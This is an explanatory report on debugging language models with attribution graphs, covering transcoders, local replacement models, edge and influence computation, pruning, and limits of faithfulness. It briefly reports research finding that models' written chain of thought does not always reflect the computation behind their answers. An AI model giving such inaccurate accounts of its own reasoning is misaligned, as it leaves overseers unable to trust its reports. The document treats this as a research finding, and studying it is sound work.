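# Debugging AI models with attribution graphs: finding the root cause of a failure and repairing it

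## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

An attribution graph is a map of which internal parts of a language model influenced a particular output, and by how much. Researchers use these graphs to study how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, arrive at their answers. Engineers can measure how often a model fails, but they can rarely explain why it failed in a given case, and they choose the remedy largely by trial and error. The hope is that attribution graphs will make this work more like ordinary software engineering, where a person can trace a fault to its source and correct it there.

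In October 2025 the technology news site VentureBeat suggested that attribution graphs could become the foundation of a new class of "AI model debuggers". The suggestion appeared in an article about a paper by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Meta FAIR, an AI research laboratory of Meta. Developers would use these tools to find the root cause of a failure, such as too little training data or interference between tasks that compete within the model. They could then train the model further on that one problem (targeted fine-tuning) or alter selected parts of it directly (model editing), avoiding the cost of retraining the whole model. The article compared attribution graphs to the execution traces programmers use for debugging, which record the steps a program took in one run. It called the graphs "the closest thing we have" to such a trace.

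*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, which first appeared that month and was revised in February 2026, claims less. It presents a method that predicts from the shape of the graph whether a step in a model's reasoning is wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) call the method a proof of concept, tested on a single small model, and "too computationally intensive to be intended as a practical, drop-in verifier". They write from the standpoint of a developer who wants to debug a model, and they corrected two arithmetic mistakes by changing an internal value while the model ran, which left the model itself unchanged. They did not trace either mistake to the training data or try to fix it by editing or fine-tuning the model. VentureBeat made the step from correcting a run to repairing a model, which needs separate evidence.

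The ambition predates the article. In August 2024 the San Francisco startup Goodfire announced $7 million in funding for tools to debug and edit models, and argued that these tools could reduce the need for expensive retraining. It now markets a platform called Silico on a page titled *Build AI models the way you write software*. The announcement and the page are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, so they are evidence of demand more than of success.

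Most teams log a model's confident wrong answer, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on, according to Christian Debes, head of data analytics and AI at the firm SPRYFOX. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* (2026), he said a responsible team asks whether the problem arose in training or in use, tries similar inputs to see whether the failure is systematic, and checks how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy before turning to tools that explain the output. If he is right, a working debugger would mostly provide a diagnosis where teams now make none.

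### How programmers debug

The analogy with software debugging is only as good as the fit between the two kinds of debugging. In *Fixing the Defect*, the computer scientist Andreas Zeller describes a software failure as the end of a chain of events. A programmer writes an error in the code, called a defect. When the program runs, the defect puts a wrong value into memory, which Zeller calls an infection. The infection spreads to other values until somebody sees a wrong result, which is the failure. Debugging means following this chain backwards and breaking it.

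The running example in Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* is a small program that should sort the numbers a user gives it. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. The programmer first reproduces the failure by running the program again on the same input. She then reads a trace of the run to see what memory held at each point. The list correctly contains 11 and 14, but the sorting routine also sorts a third memory cell, just past the end of the list, which happens to hold a 0. The 0 moves to the front and pushes 14 out of the printed result. She traces the extra cell back to a line of code that gives the sorting routine a length one too large, and corrects that line.

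Zeller calls a theory a "diagnosis" only if it explains what the programmer has already observed, including the failure, and predicts what she will observe next, for instance that the failure will disappear once she applies the fix. She then runs the program on 11 and 14 again to test this. She also runs her regression tests, a set of cases that worked before, to check that the fix has not broken any of them.

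She could also have paused the program mid-run and overwritten the stray 0 with, say, 99. The program would then have correctly printed 11 and 14. This is a good experiment because it shows that the stray value causes the wrong output, but it doesn't repair the program, since the faulty line is still there the next time anyone runs it. Zhao and colleagues made corrections of this kind to their model.

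### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that Zhao and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per vector. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore about 7.4 times as probable. The software that runs the model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

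Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for a pronoun can take on information from the noun it stands for. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, multiplying the vector by a large table of numbers, applying a simple non-linear function, and multiplying the result by another table. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, attention turns x into x + attention(x), and the MLP then turns the new x into x + MLP(x). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds to it remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Because the parts combine by addition, it makes sense to ask how much each one contributed to a result, and attribution graphs are meant to answer that question.

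The tables of numbers are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each text. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likens studying weights to reading a program, in contrast to studying activations, which is observing a computation. An attribution graph describes activations, but VentureBeat's two remedies, fine-tuning and editing, change the weights. Much of the difficulty in the proposal is in using a finding about activations to decide how to change the weights.

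Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Zhao and colleagues cite considerable research finding that these steps do not always reflect the computation that produced the answer, so they are not a reliable execution trace. Someone who relied on them to debug a model could end up correcting an inaccurate account of the failure, so debugging has to examine the model's activations.

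Activations, however, come without labels. Most neurons (the individual units in the network) do not seem to correspond to one concept each, as researchers first hoped they would. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons, in which 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Only the combinations have meanings. If each neuron is one axis of a space, a combination is a direction in that space. A feature is a direction that tends to be active for a single recognisable concept or operation. Researchers find features by training auxiliary networks to pick them out. Most of the work on attribution graphs relies on one kind of auxiliary network, the transcoder. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that carries out one task, such as adding two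 numbers.

Researchers have not settled whether features are the right unit. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that neurons are far easier to interpret than the field had assumed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that explaining some of what a neuron does is easier than guaranteeing that the explanation is complete. His objection has some force for debugging, because the fault may well lie in the part of a neuron's behaviour that its label leaves out.

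### How far the comparison with software goes

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, works out the comparison in detail in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Olah treats the weights as a compiled program, which a machine can run but a person can hardly read. The network's architecture is the processor, the activations are the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature is a variable. Under this analogy, some of the programmer's steps carry over to models easily and others hardly at all.

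Reproducing a model's failure is usually easy, because the same weights, text and random choices should give the same wrong answer, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The run can also be recorded in full. Techzine's *Undo adds control-Z factor to AI coding agent root cause analysis* describes Undo, a commercial tool that records every variable, line of code and instruction in ordinary software. A developer with full access to a model can save every activation just as completely, but the record is hard to interpret. In the sorting program, the stray 0 sits in a place that the code refers to, and the code shows what the programmer meant to keep there. In a model, one of the 4,096 numbers in a vector has no name or stated purpose. An attribution graph is an attempt to supply the missing names and connections, at some loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues describe their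 attribution method as an incomplete approximation of the true flow of information.

Finding the defect is even harder because a neural network has no source code to search. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah pointed out that ordinary software starts as a design, which is written as source code and then compiled, whereas training turns an objective directly into weights. The wrong length in the sorting program is a defect because a person intended a different one, but nobody intended anything by a particular weight, so a weight can't be wrong in that sense.

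A failure may not come from a discrete defect. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 94.8 per cent of arithmetic expressions with three operators and 52.8 per cent of those with ten. Some decline is expected, because a longer expression offers more chances for error. But if each operation failed independently at the rate implied by the short expressions, the model would still solve about 84 per cent of the long ones. Something about longer expressions makes the individual steps less reliable, so a fixed error rate in one operation, such as multiplication, would not explain the drop. It is not obvious what in the model would correspond to a faulty line of code.

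Patching an MLP's weights to correct one answer can alter unrelated answers, because those weights take part in processing every token, whereas a line of code affects only the runs that execute it. Regression tests therefore matter more for a model than for most programs, but they cover less, because nobody can list everything that people might ask.

VentureBeat's two example causes, missing data and competition between tasks, are facts about how the model was trained, while a graph records a single run of the trained model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that research of this kind has generally described the mechanisms that networks have learned, and has left much to do on how and why those mechanisms form. A programmer can fix a faulty line without knowing why a colleague wrote it. Whether a model developer can likewise ignore the training history depends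 on the remedy. To edit weights, she needs to know which ones to change, but adding training data requires knowing what was missing, which she could not learn from even a perfect trace of the run.

### From a failure to a repair

Debugging can be divided into four steps. Detection establishes that an output or a reasoning step is wrong. Localisation finds where the fault appears in the text or the network. Diagnosis identifies the root cause, which is the factor that, when corrected, removes the failure and others like it. Repair changes the model to stop the failure without damaging behaviour that already worked.

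Correctly detecting a failure does not ensure that the repair will address its cause. TechTarget's *Why enterprise AI needs diagnostic intelligence*, a guest post, describes a hypothetical logistics company whose predicted arrival times suddenly become erratic. The monitoring software flags the problem and the engineers retrain the model. Days later they discover that the cause was a change in encoding by a supplier of map data. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, guards against such misdiagnosis by replaying a failure where feasible while varying the model, its instructions and its tools independently. If that does not isolate the cause, the case keeps the label "unknown". The paper also warns that a lack of similar examples in the training data does not by itself explain an error, which is a reason not to assume the first of VentureBeat's causes too quickly.

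A team can also try to fix a model without diagnosing the failure, by collecting wrong answers, writing correct ones and training on those. Sometimes that will be enough. VentureBeat's proposal in effect rests on the assumption that knowing the cause makes the repair less work or more reliable, so a fair test has to compare the two approaches.

The rest of this report presents the evidence in the order a debugger would work. It starts with recording, which includes how researchers compute an attribution graph and how closely the graph matches the model. It then discusses detection and localisation, with the Meta and Edinburgh experiments. The discussion of diagnosis covers tests for a root cause, attempts on realistic tasks, and the search for a fault's origin in training. The report ends with repair by editing or fine-tuning.

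## How an attribution graph records a model's computation

The parts of a language model add their outputs to the residual stream, so each part's contribution to the sum is easy to calculate. But each MLP applies a non-linear function to the sum it receives, and there is no single right way to divide the result among the parts that contributed to that sum. For example, if a function returns 10 when two inputs are both present and 0 when either is missing, neither input accounts for any particular share of the 10.

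In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLPs with substitutes that are easier to analyze, and hold the model's other non-linear operations fixed. The remaining computation is almost entirely addition and multiplication by constants. The Anthropic team extended a 2024 method by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda. Zhao and colleagues took the measurements for their error detector from pruned attribution graphs of the same general kind.

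### Training the transcoders

The substitute for an MLP is a transcoder, which researchers train to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It has many more features than the vectors have numbers, often at least 32 times as many, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for making attribution graphs. For a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, that would mean at least 131,000 features in each layer. Only a small fraction of them should be active at any one time.

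Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The transcoder multiplies the incoming vector by the encoder vector, number by number, and adds up the products. The feature's activation is this total if it exceeds the feature's threshold, and zero otherwise. Each active feature then adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the transcoder's output.

Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

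Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

In the left-hand term, y_ℓ is the real output of the MLP in layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it, so this term penalises inaccuracy. The right-hand term penalises the use of many features. In it, a_i is the activation of feature i, and ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of its decoder vector. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the term roughly counts the active features. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and c sets how sharply it rises. Without this penalty, the transcoder could reproduce the MLP by using thousands of features at once, and it would be no easier to understand than the MLP itself.

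The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and an average of 88 were active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, they used a transcoder with 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token.

These were cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature in layer 5, for example, can help reconstruct the MLP outputs of layer 5 and every later layer, with a separate decoder vector for each. In a per-layer transcoder, that feature would help reconstruct only the MLP output of layer 5. A cross-layer transcoder therefore reconstructs each layer's MLP output by summing the contributions from features in that layer and all earlier ones.

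Models often repeat and strengthen the same information over many layers, and the cross-layer design shortens the graph by combining these steps. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that the per-layer graph had a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to follow, but the original model may really do the work in several steps, in which case the graph misdescribes it. A developer who wants to repair the model also needs to know which layer's weights to change, and a feature that represents work done in many layers makes that harder to tell.

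Cross-layer transcoders also need more decoder weights, by a factor of about half the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one for Gemma 2 2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. They estimated 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for this training, reports 17 hours on eight H100s for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Developers train the transcoders once per model and can then make any number of graphs. But if a repair changes the model's MLPs much, the old transcoders may no longer fit the repaired model well enough for checking it.

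### Replacing the MLPs and freezing the rest

A replacement model is a copy of the original model in which trained transcoders replace all the MLPs. Small errors accumulate in this copy because each layer's slightly wrong output becomes part of the next layer's input. Even with the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts.

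To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more exact copy of the model, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and store its activations. At every layer and token position, they subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the real MLP output and add the difference back as a constant. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes. With them added, every activation and logit matches the original exactly, but only for this prompt. If one word changes, the differences have to be computed again.

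An exact match of this kind is not evidence that the transcoders work the way the MLPs do. A transcoder that always produced zeros would match just as well, because the errors would then contain the entire MLP output. The important measure is how much of the computation passes through features rather than errors.

Two non-linear operations remain outside the MLPs, and one of them is in attention. At each position, an attention head computes an attention pattern, which is a set of proportions over that position and the earlier ones, and then gathers information from those positions in those proportions. Computing the pattern involves a softmax and is non-linear, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the attention patterns from the original run as constants. With the patterns fixed, gathering the information is linear.

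The other is normalisation, in which the model divides a vector by a measure of the vector's own size before it enters attention or an MLP. Freezing this divisor at its recorded value turns the division into multiplication by a constant. The only non-linear operation left is then the threshold inside each feature, and the total compared with that threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

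### Computing the edges

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the vectors with which the model initially represents each input token, the active features, the errors, and the logits of likely next tokens. A feature that is active at two positions in the text appears as two nodes. An edge runs from a source s to a target t, and its weight is

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the linear weight between source and target. The linear weight is

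w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · e_t

Here d_s(ℓ) is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J(ℓ→t) describes how the source's contribution to layer ℓ reaches the target, whether it stays in the residual stream at the same position or moves between positions through frozen attention heads. The sum runs from the source's own layer to the last layer before the target, so with a per-layer transcoder it has a single term. The edge measures only the direct effect and excludes anything that passes through another feature.

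Software computes the edges backwards from the output, starting with the logits as targets and then moving to the features. For each target, one backward pass through the frozen model gives the edges from all earlier nodes. By default, the library that Hanna and colleagues built starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those account for 95 per cent of the probability. It can also start from the difference between two logits. This would suit debugging, where the question is usually why the model gave a wrong token a higher probability than the right one.

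To see the arithmetic, suppose a very small model has processed two tokens, "Eiffel" and "Tower", and gives the next token "Paris" a logit of 5. Three features are active, labeled *French landmark*, *tall building* and *say Paris*. Suppose also that the transcoders are perfect, so there are no error nodes. Input tokens have no activation, so their value in the table is set to 1.

| Source | Target | Activation of source | Linear weight | Edge |
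|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eiffel" | *French landmark* | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| "Tower" | *French landmark* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Tower" | *tall building* | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *French landmark* | *say Paris* | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| *tall building* | *say Paris* | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| *French landmark* | logit of "Paris" | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| *say Paris* | logit of "Paris" | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each activation is the sum of the edges entering its node if that sum exceeds the threshold, as it does here. *French landmark* receives 3 + 1 = 4, *tall building* receives 2, and *say Paris* receives 3 − 1 = 2. The logit receives 1 + 4 = 5. The negative edge means that *tall building* makes *say Paris* less active, perhaps because many cities have towers.

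### Measuring influence and pruning

A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a person needs a way to discard the unimportant ones. Individual edges don't show how much a node matters, because a node can strongly affect the output through other nodes without having a direct edge to it. In the toy graph, for example, "Eiffel" has no edge to the logit. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up a node's effects along every path to the output.

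They first drop the minus signs and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the paths of one edge, A² the paths of two edges, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Where the graph includes several logits, a node's influence on the output is the average of its influences on them, weighted by their probabilities.

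In the toy graph, *say Paris* supplies 4 of the 5 units that enter the logit, so its influence is 0.8. *French landmark* supplies the other unit directly, which gives it 0.2. It also supplies 3 of the 4 units that enter *say Paris*, ignoring signs, which adds 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, for a total of 0.8. *Tall building* acts only through *say Paris*, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. "Eiffel" supplies three quarters of the input to *French landmark*, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. "Tower" supplies the remaining quarter and all of the input to *tall building*, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4.

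| Node | Influence on the logit | Share of total | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *French landmark* | 0.8 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| *say Paris* | 0.8 | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| "Eiffel" | 0.6 | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| "Tower" | 0.4 | 14.3% | 92.9% |
| *tall building* | 0.2 | 7.1% | 100% |

The influences add up to 2.8 rather than 1 because every node on a path gets credit for it. Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps those whose cumulative share of the total is within the threshold. At the default of 80 per cent, this removes "Tower" and *tall building*, along with their edges. The method then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way, keeping those responsible for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. In this small graph, that step removes nothing more. The pruned graph is a chain from "Eiffel" to *French landmark* to *say Paris* to the output, with a direct edge from *French landmark*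 to the output.

The pruned graph summarises fairly well why the model favoured "Paris", but it omits *tall building*, which made the model less confident. If *tall building* had been inactive, the activation of *say Paris* would have been 3 and the logit 7. That logit is two units higher, which would have made "Paris" about 7.4 times as probable relative to any other token. A developer investigating why a correct answer had a low probability would need to see the node that pruning removed.

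Suppose the transcoders had missed something and an error node added another 5 to the logit. The influence of "Eiffel" would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of "Tower" from 0.4 to 0.2, and the error node would have the remaining 0.5. Error nodes have no incoming edges and no interpretable meaning, so the graph would leave half of the influence on the logit unexplained.

With the default settings, pruning typically keeps about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 per cent reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and making the graph simple enough for a person to understand. Long prompts require shortcuts before pruning, while the graph is being built. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used the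 same method, computed edges for only the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory.

### Reading the graph

Each feature is initially identified only by its layer and a number, such as feature 3,829 in layer 8, so someone has to work out what it represents. Researchers usually collect the passages on which the feature is most active and look for what they have in common. It also helps to list the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. Features in early layers often correspond to particular words in the input, and features in late layers to particular words in the output. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label.

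Several features often do the same job on a given prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues had the 18-layer model complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features were active on the word "Digital", each covering different capitalisations and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three into a supernode, a group of nodes treated as one unit. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a later attempt, which assigns features to supernodes based on how they activate across different prompts.

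*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, gives a simple example. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Austin". It might have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the graph, a "Dallas" supernode had positive edges to a "Texas" supernode, and "capital" had positive edges to "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both led to "say Austin". "Dallas" features also had direct edges to "Austin" features, so the model seemed to use both the two-step route and the shortcut.

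The graph describes the local replacement model, so the two-step account was still a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model. The "Texas" features became less active, while "say a capital" hardly changed, as expected from the graph. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma 2 2B. The most likely next token changed from "Austin", at 44 per cent, to "Sacramento", at 30 per cent, and "Austin" fell to 9 per cent. They had to raise the California features to ten times their original activations and multiply the Texas ones by −4, far from the values the model would normally produce. The test supports the claim that the state matters, but is weaker evidence of how strongly it matters in ordinary use.

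### Comparison with a software trace

Like a software trace, an attribution graph covers a single run and connects the output to the input through intermediate values. The names of these values are less reliable than variable names in a program, because each is someone's later interpretation of a quantity the model learned in training. For instance, one of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example turned out to be active specifically on text about law and government in Texas.

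A trace gives every operation equal prominence, so the programmer has to consult the source code to see which ones affected the result. An attribution graph adds estimates of these effects, recorded as its edges. The accuracy of the estimates has to be measured, and they become less reliable over many layers.

A trace of ordinary software can also be complete, whereas a graph has gaps wherever the error nodes are large. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled letters and irregular capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They suggest that the transcoders did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. This is a problem for debugging because models are more likely to fail on unusual inputs.

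The largest omission comes from freezing the attention patterns. An attribution graph shows that attention moved information between positions but not why it moved that information rather than some other, whereas a program trace can record both which branch the program took and the values that decided it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It correctly answered B. The graph attributed this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step affected the output by directing attention. If the model had chosen 1776, the graph would probably not have explained the mistake either. Researchers have begun to fill this gap. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, added a type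 of graph that includes features for attention and traces how attention patterns arise.

Graphs also leave out inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that promote declining to answer are active by default, and other features suppress them when a question is about somebody the model recognises. A model that invents facts about an unfamiliar person may do so because these default features were wrongly suppressed, in which case the graph omits the most important node. A software trace also omits lines that didn't run, but a programmer can find them in the source code. Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, such as Michael Batkin, and concentrated on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. A developer could use the same strategy to debug a failure if they can find a similar prompt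 on which the model succeeds.

The nearest equivalent of source code would be a map of connections that holds for all prompts. Part of every edge comes from a fixed weight between two features. Ameisen and colleagues call these virtual weights and computed them independently of any prompt. The resulting map made sense for simple addition. Elsewhere it was hard to interpret, because many pairs of features have large virtual weights between them but are never active together, so the connection has no effect. A developer who finds a suspicious edge in one graph therefore can't easily look up where else it matters.

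Finally, an attribution graph covers less of a run than a software trace can. A model produces text in a loop that runs once for each token, and the graph covers only one pass, while a software trace can cover them all. Suppose a model writes "12 × 7 = 82" early in a long solution, reasons correctly from there, and ends with a wrong total. By the time it computes the total, "82" is part of the input, so even a good graph for the total could trace the error back no further than "82". To find out why the model wrote "82", the developer needs another graph for that earlier token.

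Following such a chain is feasible if each graph points clearly to one earlier token, but the number of graphs to inspect multiplies if each points to several. The graphs also get larger as the text gets longer. At 88 active features per token, a graph that explains only the next token after a 1,000-token text has about 88,000 feature nodes and nearly 4 billion possible edges between them.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats full graphs of long chains of thought as too computationally demanding and traces only selected tokens in each sentence. It selects tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would most change the rest of the sentence and what follows. This makes the computation manageable, but it may miss the token where the fault began, because the model may have been quite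 certain of that token, as it can be when it writes "82".

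## How closely the graph matches the model, and what it costs to read

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published case studies were among the successes. The estimate is only a rough guide for debugging, because the researchers were judging their own method and the proportion could well be different for prompts where the model fails. A graph can fail to explain an output, or explain it wrongly, for several known reasons.

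### A different route to the same answer

In a deliberately hard test, the replacement for the 18-layer research model matched the original's next token only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded trivial continuations. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text. The average error in reconstructing the MLP outputs was about 11.5 per cent for the research model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the Haiku transcoder had three times as many features.

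*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives the 50 per cent figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match on 98.7 per cent of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used the prompts from its own experiment, so the two numbers aren't comparable. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model performed nearly as well when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but that its performance fell when they replaced every layer across the whole image. A developer would need to measure the match on her own model and kind of prompt.

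Even if the replacement model's outputs always matched the original's, the two could still work differently, and comparing outputs would not reveal it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that stands in for a human patient. The readable parts of the transcoder may correspond to nothing in the original. For example, a calculator that adds column by column and one that looks up totals in a table can agree on every sum anyone tries. But they will break in different ways, so studying one would be a poor way to find the fault in the other.

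Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the size of the effects diverged more than their direction. The researchers suspect this is because the replacement model does not recompute the normalisation. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed the activations better.

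They also checked the graph's estimates against experiments on the original model. For 20 prompts, they suppressed each feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between the estimated influence and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features to test first. It is less reliable over many layers, which makes it harder to trace a wrong answer back to an early cause.

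### What the graph leaves out

Two scores measure how much of a computation passes through features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens. In the Eiffel Tower example, adding the error node would make this score 0.5. The completeness score gives partial credit for a node whose immediate inputs are mostly features, even if errors enter further back.

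The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph made for this prompt with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The per-layer graph was nearly as complete at each individual step, but almost two thirds of the influence traced back to errors rather than to the prompt. These scores are from a single prompt, not averages.

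Neither score measures what the graph omits because attention is frozen. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. Researchers had already worked out this mechanism in small models by other methods. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed "Sally" in the text leading to "Sally" in the output, but not the search for "Aunt", because that search determines the attention pattern, which the graph holds fixed.

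Pruning can remove a cause that is spread over many features. Suppose 100 features each supply 0.2 per cent of the total influence. Together they supply 20 per cent, about as much as the default threshold discards, so the pruned graph could omit them all. Transcoders make this more likely because they split concepts into narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. When pruning cut the acronym graph from 236 nodes to 55, completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

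### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that research on the internals of AI models has a similar weakness and a deeper one.

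Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so it had learned nothing. Some of its internal values still correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A standard correction for multiple comparisons deals with this case, but it does not help when a result beats chance and a random network would have done about as well. The paper also cites studies in which circuit-finding methods and sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders, produced plausible explanations of random networks. These results do not cover attribution graphs, but there is no obvious reason why the graphs would avoid the same problem.

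The deeper weakness is that incompatible explanations can fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation e as a simplified model that should correctly answer a set of questions about the real one, such as what the output would be if a certain feature were inactive. Its error is

L(e) = E_q [ D(answer_model(q), answer_e(q)) ]

where D measures the difference between the two answers to question q, and E_q is the average over the questions. The evidence singles out one explanation only if no other candidate has an equally low error. Whether that happens depends on the questions.

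Suppose a model can produce "Austin" from "Dallas" either through the intermediate step "Texas" or by a memorised shortcut, and either route is enough alone. One explanation includes only the Texas route and another only the shortcut.

| Routes left active | Real model's answer | Prediction if only the Texas route matters | Prediction if only the shortcut matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Austin | Austin | Austin |
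| Texas route | Austin | Austin | Not Austin |
| Shortcut | Austin | Not Austin | Austin |
| Neither | Not Austin | Not Austin | Not Austin |

A common test of a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether the model's output stays the same. If a model can reach an answer by either of two routes, two explanations that each describe only one route will both pass, because each test leaves the described route active. Both explanations are still wrong, and a developer who believed either might correct a false association in one route and find that the model still gave the wrong answer by the other. Méloux and colleagues consider this kind of redundancy prevalent in neural networks. They cite exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

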